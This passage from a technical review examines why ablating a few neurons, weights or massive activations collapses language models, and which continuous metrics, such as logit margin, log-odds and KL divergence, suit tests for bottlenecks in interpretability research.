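| Tropeano and colleagues, ARC-Easy | Untested. Calibration shows that probabilities move during the plateau, but not whether the margin drops suddenly. |
| Song and colleagues, MMLU | Not applicable. They removed single layers and used accuracy throughout. |

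## Which collapses come from the network or from the ablation itself?

The choice of metric cannot explain every abrupt collapse, because the loss itself can jump when researchers zero a handful of neurons in a language model. Such a jump may still be an artifact of the ablation method. In the best-tested case, replacing a few very large activations with zeros destroys the model, while replacing them with their averages does almost no harm. Redundant and backup components can also make the margin drop abruptly, even in a network without a bottleneck.

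### Zeroing a handful of neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model useless. They gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and 100 copies with strong random noise added to the token encodings, then ranked the neurons by how much the noise changed their activations on average. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

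This took 3 to 45 neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most were in the down-projection, the matrix that turns a feedforward block's internal activations into the vector the block adds to the residual stream. A "neuron" there appears to be one coordinate of that vector.

Three of the largest models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks after the ablation. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so a model that guessed in the required format would score about 25%. The zeros therefore show that the models no longer wrote readable answers, but they don't measure how much knowledge the models had lost.

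### The loss jumps too

Qin and colleagues report the probability that one 70-billion-parameter model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. The table converts this probability to loss and to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Paris" to the total probability of all other tokens. In a choice between two tokens, the log-odds equal the margin.

| Neurons zeroed | Probability of "Paris" | Loss | Log-odds |
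|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.78 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | 12.2 | −12.2 |

The second removal lowers the log-odds by 1.2 and the third by 12.0. The bend that softmax puts in a loss curve can't produce this difference, because that bend doesn't affect log-odds. "Paris" is still the top choice after two removals and ranks 30,698th after three, so a pass-or-fail metric would show the same sudden drop and miss only the damage from the second removal.

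This is a single prompt, but Qin and colleagues also zeroed every possible combination of the four critical neurons in two smaller Llama models and measured perplexity on ordinary text. Converted to loss, the increases are:

| Neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Any two | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Any three | 0.24 to 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.81 |
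| All four | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Whatever order the four neurons are removed in, the loss hardly changes over the first three removals and then jumps at the fourth. In the smaller model, the effects of removing each neuron alone add up to 0.09, less than a hundredth of the effect of removing all four together, so the effects are not additive.

### Worse than guessing

The most striking figures in the study are perplexities, which exaggerate the abruptness because perplexity is the exponential of loss. Suppose a model starts with a perplexity of 10 and each removal adds 2 to its loss. After seven removals its perplexity is 12 million, and the seventh removal accounts for 86% of that. When perplexity is plotted on a linear axis, this steady increase in loss looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

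Averaging can inflate the figures further. Qin and colleagues describe some of them as average perplexities over 1,000 texts. If they averaged perplexities rather than losses, a few texts could dominate the result. For example, two texts with losses of 2 and 50 have an average perplexity equivalent to a loss of 49.3.

Even so, the collapse of Gemma-7B is too large to be only a loss of information. Zeroing three neurons raised its perplexity from 10 to 6 × 10²¹, and its loss from 2.3 to 50. A model that guessed uniformly among a million tokens, more than any of these models has in its vocabulary, would have a loss of only 13.8, and seven of the 21 models did worse than that.

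To reach a loss of 50, a network must put almost all of its probability on wrong tokens. A network that had no information about the text could still spread its probability over many tokens and have a much lower loss. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models answered each of five simple questions with a row of backslashes. Such confident errors suggest that the later layers received activations far outside their normal range, which is one form of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

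Other models were less damaged. Qwen2.5-32B reached a perplexity of about 100 after 45 removals, which corresponds to a loss of 4.6 and is far better than uniform guessing.

Qin and colleagues call the pattern a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change of state. Six of their models collapsed at the third ablated neuron, so the curve up to the collapse has only four points, including the intact model. Qwen2.5-32B would pass their threshold tests even if ablating the 45th neuron had added only 0.46 to the loss on the test passage, out of a total rise of at least 2.3, so that model could have declined fairly gradually.

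### One weight and a few huge activations

Earlier studies had found that removing a tiny part of a network can severely damage its performance. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in the original Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights instead left accuracy at 69%.

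Removing the weight made the model's predictions less certain. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. The damaged model's loss on WikiText-2 was 7.1, so it did not make the extremely confident errors seen in Gemma-7B.

Yu and colleagues call this weight a super weight. It creates an exceptionally large activation in an early layer, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the network. To test whether the activation explained the damage, they removed the weight but restored the activation. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost quality, measured by average accuracy. The recovery in loss, calculated from their perplexities, was only about 10% on both WikiText-2 and C4. With the activation restored, two of the seven accuracy scores matched the intact network's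 to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

A later replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models. In two other models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect, which means that size alone is a poor way to find super weights. This doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, who located them by looking for spikes in activations instead.

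Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied the large activations themselves. For a short sentence in Llama-2 7B, they found at most four among some 40,000 activations at one layer. The largest was about 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. The large activations occurred only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. Yu and colleagues' super weight for this model also writes its output to coordinate 2533, and the two studies agree on a coordinate in the 13-billion-parameter model as well.

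### Zero against the mean

Sun and colleagues then ran the comparison that is missing from most studies of collapse. They replaced the massive activations at the layer where these first appear, once with zeros and once with their average values over 100 texts:

| Replacement | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
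| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Replacing the activations with zero or with their mean removes the information they carry about the current text. Replacing them with the mean does no noticeable harm, so the collapse must come from the value zero rather than from lost information.

The network needs large values in those places, but it uses them as constants. Sun and colleagues found that later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry massive activations, and that models trained with an explicit constant in the attention block did not develop such activations. The network therefore needs a component that supplies a constant for a different reason than it needs a bottleneck, which has to process each input.

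Normalisation may be one reason why setting large activations to zero does so much damage. Llama models divide each token's vector by its root mean square before every block. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of them at 2,557 and −1,507 (the averages for Llama-2 7B) and the others at about 0.5 in size. Its root mean square is 46. Zeroing the two large values reduces the root mean square to 0.5, so after the division all the other coordinates are about 93 times larger than they would have been without the ablation.

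Mean ablation preserves a massive activation only if the average is taken over the positions where that activation occurs. If one token out of 4,096 carries an activation of 2,557 and the others are near zero, the average over all tokens is about 0.6, and inserting that value would remove the massive activation almost as completely as inserting zero. Resampling has the same problem if the replacement comes from a random position in another text.

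### Do the critical neurons work the same way?

Qin and colleagues did not try mean or resampled ablation, but they did multiply the critical neurons' activations by various factors. These are the losses for two of their 70-billion-parameter models, calculated from the reported perplexities:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
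| 0.3 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 0 | 15.2 | 10.0 |
| −1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| −5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Multiplying the activations by 0.3 does far more damage than multiplying them by −1. Lost information can't explain this, because multiplying by 0.3 keeps the sign of each activation and all the information it carries. The result fits the idea that later layers depend on these activations being large. Multiplying by −1 reverses their sign but keeps their size, so their root mean square stays the same.

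Scaling activations by intermediate factors also shows the cliff in more detail than removing whole neurons does. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations adds only 0.1 to the loss. Lowering the factor from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 5.9, and lowering it from 0.3 to zero adds another 7.5. The loss therefore stays nearly flat until the factor reaches 0.5 and then climbs at a roughly steady rate, so part of the apparent suddenness comes from removing neurons whole.

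Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons they ablated are not just outliers in scale. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but does not show whether the activations are unusually large. They also report that a measure of normalisation changed by exactly zero in every layer. But zeroing these neurons changes the vectors in later layers, so an exact zero suggests that the measure could not respond to the ablation. The collapse also remained when they removed one normalisation step at a time, but all the other steps were still in place.

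A stronger point in their favour is that ranking neurons by activation size did not identify the critical set. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing the top 1,000 neurons raised perplexity only modestly. If the critical neurons produce massive activations, the ranking should have placed them near the top, unless it averaged over all tokens, which would dilute large values that occur at only one or two. Mean ablation at those tokens would help settle the question.

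Zeroing an ordinary component also does more damage than removing its information requires. Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should answer "John". For the median attention head or feedforward block, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods delete the same information, so most of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this task came from the replacement value.

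### A slow decline before the collapse

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) zeroed neurons in two models that describe images. They used two continuous metrics, perplexity and the CLIP score. The CLIP score measures how well a description matches its image. In LLaVA-1.5, zeroing four neurons gradually lowered the CLIP score from 31 to 21 while perplexity stayed stable. Zeroing a fifth raised perplexity several thousandfold.

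Lu and colleagues interpret the first stage as a decline in expression that leaves comprehension intact. But the CLIP score fell below 22 in that stage, which by their own threshold means the text matched the image no better than chance, so the model had stopped doing its task before perplexity rose sharply. When they zeroed most of the component that passes image information to the language model, the CLIP score again fell below 22 but perplexity rose no more than about fivefold, so a researcher who tracked only perplexity would have missed the failure.

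The second stage is sudden partly by definition. They counted a collapse only if perplexity rose at least tenfold in a single step, which ruled out gradual declines. For the other model, InstructBLIP, each step removed 100 neurons, so the loss could have risen steadily within a step.

When they zeroed neurons in the down-projection instead, LLaVA-1.5 collapsed after four, two in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. Its language model descends from Llama-2 7B, where massive activations appear in the second layer and fade in the last few. The two neurons in the second layer may therefore create these activations, and the two in the second-to-last layer may cancel them.

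InstructBLIP lost at least 1,000 neurons before it collapsed, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to greater robustness. But they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by a gradient, a product that estimates how strongly each neuron affects the loss. InstructBLIP's language model descends from the original Llama-7B, which Yu and colleagues broke by removing one weight. InstructBLIP may therefore have seemed robust because the ranking placed its critical neurons far down the list.

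### AND and OR arrangements

Some non-linear responses come from how the network's components combine, rather than from the replacement value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that complicate ablation experiments. In an AND arrangement, the task needs both components, as when a later attention head depends on an earlier one. In an OR arrangement, either component is enough, as with two redundant heads.

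Suppose two components together contribute 4.0 to the margin. The table gives the loss of margin after each removal:

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| AND | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| OR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

When the network needs both components of a pair (AND), removing one collapses the margin and removing the other does no further damage. When either component is enough (OR), the margin collapses only after both are removed. Both drops are abrupt even in a continuous metric, but only the AND pair behaves like a bottleneck, since the network can do the job with either component of an OR pair.

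Qin and colleagues found that any one of their four critical neurons is enough to keep the loss close to normal, which fits an OR arrangement much better than an AND arrangement, where removing any one neuron should break the network. Yet they suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each one depends on the others, which describes AND. They also say that the remaining neurons can partly compensate, which agrees with the measurements.

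Random removals can conceal such a dependency. As a control, Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 neurons in an earlier part of Llama-3.2-1B's feedforward blocks in each of 100 random draws. Average perplexity rose from 18 to 113, with a standard deviation of 191. If 80 draws had left perplexity at 18 and the other 20 had raised it to 500, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as those reported. The moderate average may therefore combine harmless draws with a minority that did serious damage.

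### Backup components

Some components contribute little in the intact network but take over when others are ablated. In the sentences about Mary and John, certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate one of them, another head that did little before starts to copy the name. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath's team found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

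This can create a plateau and then a fall in the margin itself. For example, suppose four main heads each add 1.0 to the margin and the rest of the network subtracts 1.0. A backup head adds nothing while all four work. When some are ablated, it replaces 70% of their lost contribution.

| Heads removed | Margin, backup removed last | Margin, backup removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
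| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the backup head is removed last, the first four removals lower the margin by 0.3 each and the fifth lowers it by 2.8. A researcher would see an abrupt drop under any metric and might conclude that the fifth head is a bottleneck, although the intact network doesn't use it. If the backup head is removed first, the margin doesn't change at that step and then falls in a straight line.

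Ranking the heads by their separate effects produces the misleading order. Removing one main head alone causes a drop of 0.3, and removing the backup alone causes none, so the backup ranks last and is removed last. The ranking also understates the contribution of each main head, which is 1.0 in the intact network.

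## Which continuous metrics suit a test for a bottleneck?

The best metric for a bottleneck test is each test item's logit margin, because components add to the logits almost linearly. Probability and the Brier score are also continuous, but like accuracy, they can make steady damage look abrupt. Any metric can mislead, so researchers also need to check for general damage to the network.

### Why continuity is not enough

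A continuous metric can be almost as abrupt as accuracy. Suppose a researcher measures the probability of the correct token in a choice between two tokens, dividing the logits by 0.1 before applying softmax. This probability falls from 99.3% to 0.7% as the correct token's logit margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

Rescoring can also remove a cliff. Suppose a metric gives 10, 9.9, 9.8, 2 and 1.9 after zero, one, two, three and four removals. A new score could map these values to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and rise smoothly in between. It would rank all outputs in the same order as the old one, but the curve would be a straight line. This works for any curve that falls with every removal. If f(n) is the performance after n removals, the inverse of f turns each performance value back into n, so the negative of that inverse falls by exactly 1 with each removal.

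A researcher therefore has to choose a metric based on how the network computes its answer, not on whether the metric's curve looks straight or shows a cliff. The choice depends on whether the metric is linear in the components' contributions. Its units don't matter, because multiplying a metric by a constant doesn't change the shape of its curve.

### The argument for logits

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for transformers. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs and, apart from normalisation, the difference between two logits is the stream's position along one fixed direction. A component can easily add 1 to that difference, but it can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points, because it would have to adjust its output to the outputs of all the other components.

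Their example is a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it raises the logit difference between Mary and John by 1, whatever the rest of the network does. If Mary and John were the only two options, it would raise Mary's probability by 23 percentage points when their logits were otherwise equal, but by only 1.1 points when Mary's was already 4.0 higher.

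The argument has two limits. One is layer normalisation, whose scaling factor varies. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) treats this step as roughly linear because the factor varies little between inputs in a trained model, but an ablation can change it far more. Suppose a component has no effect on the answer but supplies half the squared length of the final vector, at right angles to everything else. Removing it shortens the vector by 29%, so normalisation makes what is left 41% larger than before, and a margin of 4.0 becomes 5.7. A researcher can detect this by recording the scaling factor along with the logits.

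The other limit, which Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that the argument fails where a component's output depends on the logit difference it receives. A proportional response is not a problem. If a late head always cancels a fifth of the difference, each removal has four fifths of the effect it would have without that head. But suppose the head cancels only the part above 4.0, and the earlier components supply 6.0 in equal shares of 0.5. The first four removals then have no effect on the output, and each later one lowers it by 0.5.

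That plateau is a real feature of the network, so a good metric should show it. Measuring damage in logits removes the bends that the scoring adds to the curve but keeps the ones that the network produces, so the curve may still not be straight.

### Seven metrics compared

In the table, x is a token's logit and p is the probability of the correct token. The third column assumes that a given logit shifts by the same amount with every removal.

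| Metric | Formula | Curve under equal shifts in the logits | Where it goes flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | x(correct) − x(chosen wrong answer) | Straight | Nowhere |
| Margin | x(correct) − x(strongest wrong answer) | Straight, but steeper after another wrong answer takes the lead | Nowhere |
| Log-odds | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Straight if only the correct token's logit changes | Nowhere |
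| Log-probability, or minus the loss | ln p | Almost flat, then almost straight | p close to 1 |
| Probability | p | S-shaped | p close to 0 or 1 |
| Brier score | Sum over tokens of (probability − target)², where the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest | S-shaped | p close to 0 or 1 |
| KL divergence | Sum over tokens of intact probability × ln(intact probability / ablated probability) | Slow at first, then often almost straight | Close to the intact network |

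### Logit difference, margin and log-odds

The logit difference, the margin and the log-odds are identical when there are only two possible tokens. With more tokens, the logit difference compares the correct token with one fixed wrong token, the margin compares it with whichever wrong token has the highest logit, and the log-odds compare it with all the wrong tokens combined.

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prefer log-odds to probability because if one token's logit rises by c and the others stay the same, its log-odds rise by exactly c. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.2 logits, although the probability changes by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. A network can therefore lose 9.2 logits of margin with little visible change in a plot of probability.

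But log-odds are not always additive when the logits are. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 6.0, wrong answer A has 3.0 and wrong answer B has 0.0. Two components each hold B down by 3.0 and do nothing else:

| Ablated | Correct answer minus B | Margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.95 |
| Either component | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.31 |
| Both components | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.05 |

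The logit difference with B falls by 3.0 with each removal. The margin doesn't change at the first removal, because A is still at least as strong as B, and falls by 3.0 at the second. Someone who saw only the margin could conclude that either component is enough for the task. The log-odds show a weaker form of this effect, falling by 0.6 and then by 2.4. When a margin curve suddenly steepens, the researcher should check whether the strongest wrong answer changed at that point. If it did, a plot of the logit difference for each wrong answer shows whether the damage was steady.

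Wang and colleagues saw a similar departure from additivity in a real network. They asked Llama-2 chat models to complete facts but forbade one word, which was sometimes the correct answer. Forbidding the answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average. They split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components and copied component outputs from runs where the answer was forbidden into runs where a different word was forbidden. Copying the outputs of the top 35 components suppressed the answer as strongly as copying all of them. The components' joint effect on the log-odds was larger than the sum of their separate effects, except when only a few were copied.

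Wang and colleagues held all other outputs fixed in this experiment, so no component could respond to another. The discrepancy must therefore come from the final normalisation or from how log-odds combine tokens. It was smaller in the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The logit difference has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every token except the chosen two. This helps exclude components that raise the logits of all names equally. But a broken network that writes only backslashes could still give "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris", and the logit difference would look normal. The margin would be negative, because the backslash would be the strongest wrong answer.

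### How general damage moves a logit difference

Damage unrelated to the task can also pull a logit difference towards zero. Suppose "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" has 6, and an ablation disturbs the whole network and halves all its logits. The difference falls from 6 to 3, although nothing specific to the location of landmarks has changed. The margin can shrink in the same way.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can create false positives in experiments that restore activations instead of removing them. In such an experiment, the researcher runs the network on a corrupted prompt that leads it to the wrong answer, then replaces one component's output with its output from the original prompt. If the logit difference rises, the component seems to carry the missing information. But any change that pushes the network towards guessing can also raise the logit difference,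 because it makes the wrong answer less likely.

For example, suppose the right answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's is +4.9 in the intact run and −4.9 in the corrupted run, where the two log-probabilities are −5.0 and −0.1. A patch that wrecks the network, so that it assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens, brings the difference to zero. The patch seems to have recovered half the lost performance, but the probability of the right answer has fallen from 0.7% to 0.002%.

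Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. In an ablation experiment, measuring the network's predictions on unrelated text helps too. If the same removal that reduces the margin also makes those predictions worse, the removed component probably supports much more than the task.

### Log-probability, probability and the Brier score

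Log-probability is minus the loss, so its curve has the same elbow, upside down. It also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. The log-probability of "Mary" can rise because the network favours Mary over John or because it favours names in general, and the metric doesn't distinguish the two.

Probability changes little with the margin when it is close to 0 or 1. The table shows how three metrics respond when the margin in a two-way choice falls in equal steps from 6.0. KL divergence compares each row with the first.

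| Margin | Probability | Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| −2.0 | 11.9% | 1.55 | 2.10 |
| −4.0 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 3.99 |
| −6.0 | 0.2% | 1.99 | 5.97 |

Probability and the Brier score both make 77% of their total change between margins of 2.0 and −2.0, which is a third of the margin's full range. The change looks nearly abrupt even though the damage is steady, so replacing accuracy with either metric doesn't rule out a scoring artifact.

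With more than two options, the Brier score also depends on how the network spreads probability across the wrong ones. If the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong token has the other 0.6, the score is 0.72. If six wrong tokens have 0.1 each, it is 0.42. Some of this dependence is reasonable, since the network's top choice is wrong in the first case and right in the second. But the score can also improve because a network has become less overconfident, as Du and colleagues pointed out in the dispute over emergent abilities.

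### What KL divergence measures

Improvements and losses can't cancel out in KL divergence, which Heimersheim and Nanda see as an advantage when some components lower performance. But KL divergence also measures changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift from one acceptable wording to another.

The KL divergence curve starts almost flat even if the intact network is undecided. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes, weighted by the intact network's probabilities, so doubling the changes quadruples the divergence. In an evenly balanced two-way choice, a shift of 0.2 in the margin gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and a shift of 0.4 gives 0.020. Steady damage therefore produces a slow start followed by a rise under this metric, so that shape isn't evidence of a bottleneck.

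When the intact network assigns the right answer a probability near 1, KL divergence nearly equals the increase in loss. The two differ most on tokens where the intact network spreads its probability over several answers or favors a wrong one.

### The same experiment under two metrics

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the metric affects conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They used 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted each one by swapping in a different subject. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring feedforward blocks at one token position and measured how far the original answer recovered.

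Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the network retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject's name. To measure how strongly the results favoured that position, Zhang and Nanda added up the recovery over all layers at the last subject token and divided it by the total at the middle subject tokens. They repeated this with another form of corruption, which adds random noise to the encodings of the subject tokens.

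| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject, the last token seemed to matter more than four times as much as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more by logit difference. When they used noise instead, which position seemed to matter more depended on the metric.

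Softmax can produce a gap of this size. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1% after corruption. Restoring 2 logits raises it to 6.9%, and restoring 4 logits raises it to 36%. The second effect is twice as large in logits but almost six times as large in probability. The experiment doesn't show which ratio is right, since nobody knows independently how much each of these positions contributes in GPT-2 XL. But it shows that a result can look sharply localised under one continuous metric and diffuse under another.

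Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to lower performance on the sentences about Mary and John. After corruption, the probability of the original answer averaged only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. A head counted as harmful if its effect was below about −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so probability missed it, while logit difference and KL divergence detected both. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this metric missed both heads, but logit difference still detected them.

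The same floor hides later damage in an ablation curve. Once the probability is close to zero, removing more components can't lower it visibly, however much those components contribute. The curve flattens, which makes the earlier drop look as if it had destroyed the whole mechanism.

### Partial effects and flipped answers

Makelov and colleagues compared a logit-based metric with a pass-or-fail one on the same kind of sentence. They exchanged activations in GPT-2 small between two versions of a sentence that named the people in opposite order, with the aim of making the model give the wrong name. Their main metric was the fractional logit difference decrease:

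1 − (logit difference after the exchange / logit difference before).

The metric is 0% if nothing changes and 100% if the two names end up tied. The paper also reports interchange accuracy, the share of sentences in which the model now preferred the wrong name.

| What they exchanged | Fractional decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in a feedforward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
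| The whole feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found from the gradient of certain heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Exchanging the single direction in the feedforward block removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name but flipped hardly any answers. The average logit difference was about 3.5 beforehand, so it stayed well above zero for most sentences after the exchange. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would reliably change the answer, although each looks unimportant when measured by accuracy.

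In the third row, the mean decrease is above 100% but fewer than half of the answers flipped, so an average isn't enough even in logits. A mean decrease that large suggests that the typical answer flipped, and Makelov and colleagues interpret such values that way. The values for some sentences must have fallen far below zero while others stayed above it, which a plot of individual items would show.

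A good metric can't correct for an intervention that puts the network in an unusual state. In their study, exchanging the whole feedforward block had almost no effect, and they concluded that the single direction works by activating a normally dormant pathway. The 46.7% is a real change in the output, but it doesn't mean that the network normally uses that direction for the task.

### Ratios and their averages

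Researchers often report logit differences as a percentage of the intact network's value, and the result depends on whether they average or divide first. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a circuit, a set of components that supposedly does the task with Mary and John. The original study ablated everything outside the circuit, averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided, and reported that 87% of the logit difference remained. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the result was substantially higher.

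A small example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Prompt | Intact logit difference | After ablation | Percentage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10,000% |
| **Average** | **2.67** | **2.33** | **3,383%** |

The ratio of the averages is 87%, while the average of the ratios is 3,383%. The third prompt dominates the average of the ratios because the intact network gave the competing answers nearly equal scores on it. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with values in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of the averages is not inflated in this way, but it hides how poorly the circuit matched the full network on many individual prompts.

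Dividing each item's margin by its intact value changes the average ablation curve by giving the most weight to items whose intact margins were close to zero. The shape of any single item's curve stays the same, since each item has its own fixed divisor. To avoid the uneven weighting, it is better for a bottleneck test to plot the margins in logits without dividing.

### What an area leaves out

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, summarize a whole curve in one number. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance. The benchmark then keeps a growing share of the top-ranked connections, ablates the rest and calculates faithfulness:

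(logit difference of the circuit − logit difference with everything ablated) / (logit difference of the full network − logit difference with everything ablated).

This is an ablation curve in reverse, from a network with almost nothing left to the complete one. The benchmark reports two areas. The area under the curve is larger when a method finds components that help with the task. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is smaller when the circuits behave like the full network, including its faults.

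Neither area shows whether the curve rises gradually or abruptly. Both areas are 0.5 if faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and also if it stays at 0 until half the connections are in place and then jumps to 1. This isn't a flaw in the benchmark, which is meant to rank methods, but its scores can't show whether there is a bottleneck.

The choice of circuit sizes also limits what even the full curve could show. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, with none between 50% and 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25 whether faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 at 55% or at 95%. The exact areas would be 0.45 and 0.05, respectively.

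Any distortion in a metric also affects the area under its curve. Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, replaced the layers of a small model one by one with blocks from a larger model and compared replacement orders by the area under the perplexity curve. They also defined a version that uses loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If five successive models have losses of 8, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, the first model accounts for 94% of the area in perplexity but 28% of the area in loss.

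### Answers of several tokens

Most of the evidence for logit difference comes from tasks with one-token answers. Mueller and colleagues excluded two model families from their arithmetic task because those models treat each digit as a separate token. For longer answers, a researcher can either let the network generate the whole answer or supply the correct earlier tokens and measure its prediction of the next one.

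The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the correct preceding tokens supplied. This metric is continuous and requires no text generation, but one token can dominate it. For example, an ablated network that can no longer produce the capital of Argentina might give "Buenos" a probability of 0.25% and then, once "Buenos" is supplied, give "Aires" 99%. The sum is −6.0, almost entirely from the first token. Averaging over the two tokens would halve the apparent damage.

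The sum also has an elbow wherever a token's log-probability has one, so recording each token's margin is better. The smallest of these margins is a continuous counterpart of greedy exact match. Like the margin over several wrong answers, it can steepen, in this case when a different token comes to have the smallest margin, so it helps to keep the other margins too.

When the right and wrong answers are single tokens, the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their logits, because both tokens share the same softmax denominator. In longer answers, this no longer holds after the two diverge, because the later tokens follow different text and so have different softmax denominators. If the right answer is 9724, the wrong one is 9734, and each digit is a token, the cleanest comparison is between the logits of 2 and 3 after "97".

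Supplying the correct prefix can also hide a failure. In a maths problem with written working, the prefix contains the intermediate results, so an ablated network may predict the later steps well even if it could never have found those results itself. Free generation exposes this failure, but it also penalizes early slips and unexpected wording. Token edit distance would make the score for free text more gradual, but it measures the text, not the logits behind it. Testing the same items with and without the supplied prefix shows how much of the drop in performance comes from damaged predictions and how much from errors that build on one another.

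### Board games and other tasks with several right answers

Some researchers study transformers that learn a board game such as Othello from lists of moves, with one token for each square. A position usually has several legal moves, so there is no single correct token and the ordinary margin doesn't apply. A natural replacement is the log-odds of making a legal move:

ln(total probability of legal moves / total probability of illegal moves).

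Wang and colleagues' result extends to this case. If the logits of all legal moves rise by c and the logits of illegal moves stay the same, the log-odds of a legal move rise by exactly c.

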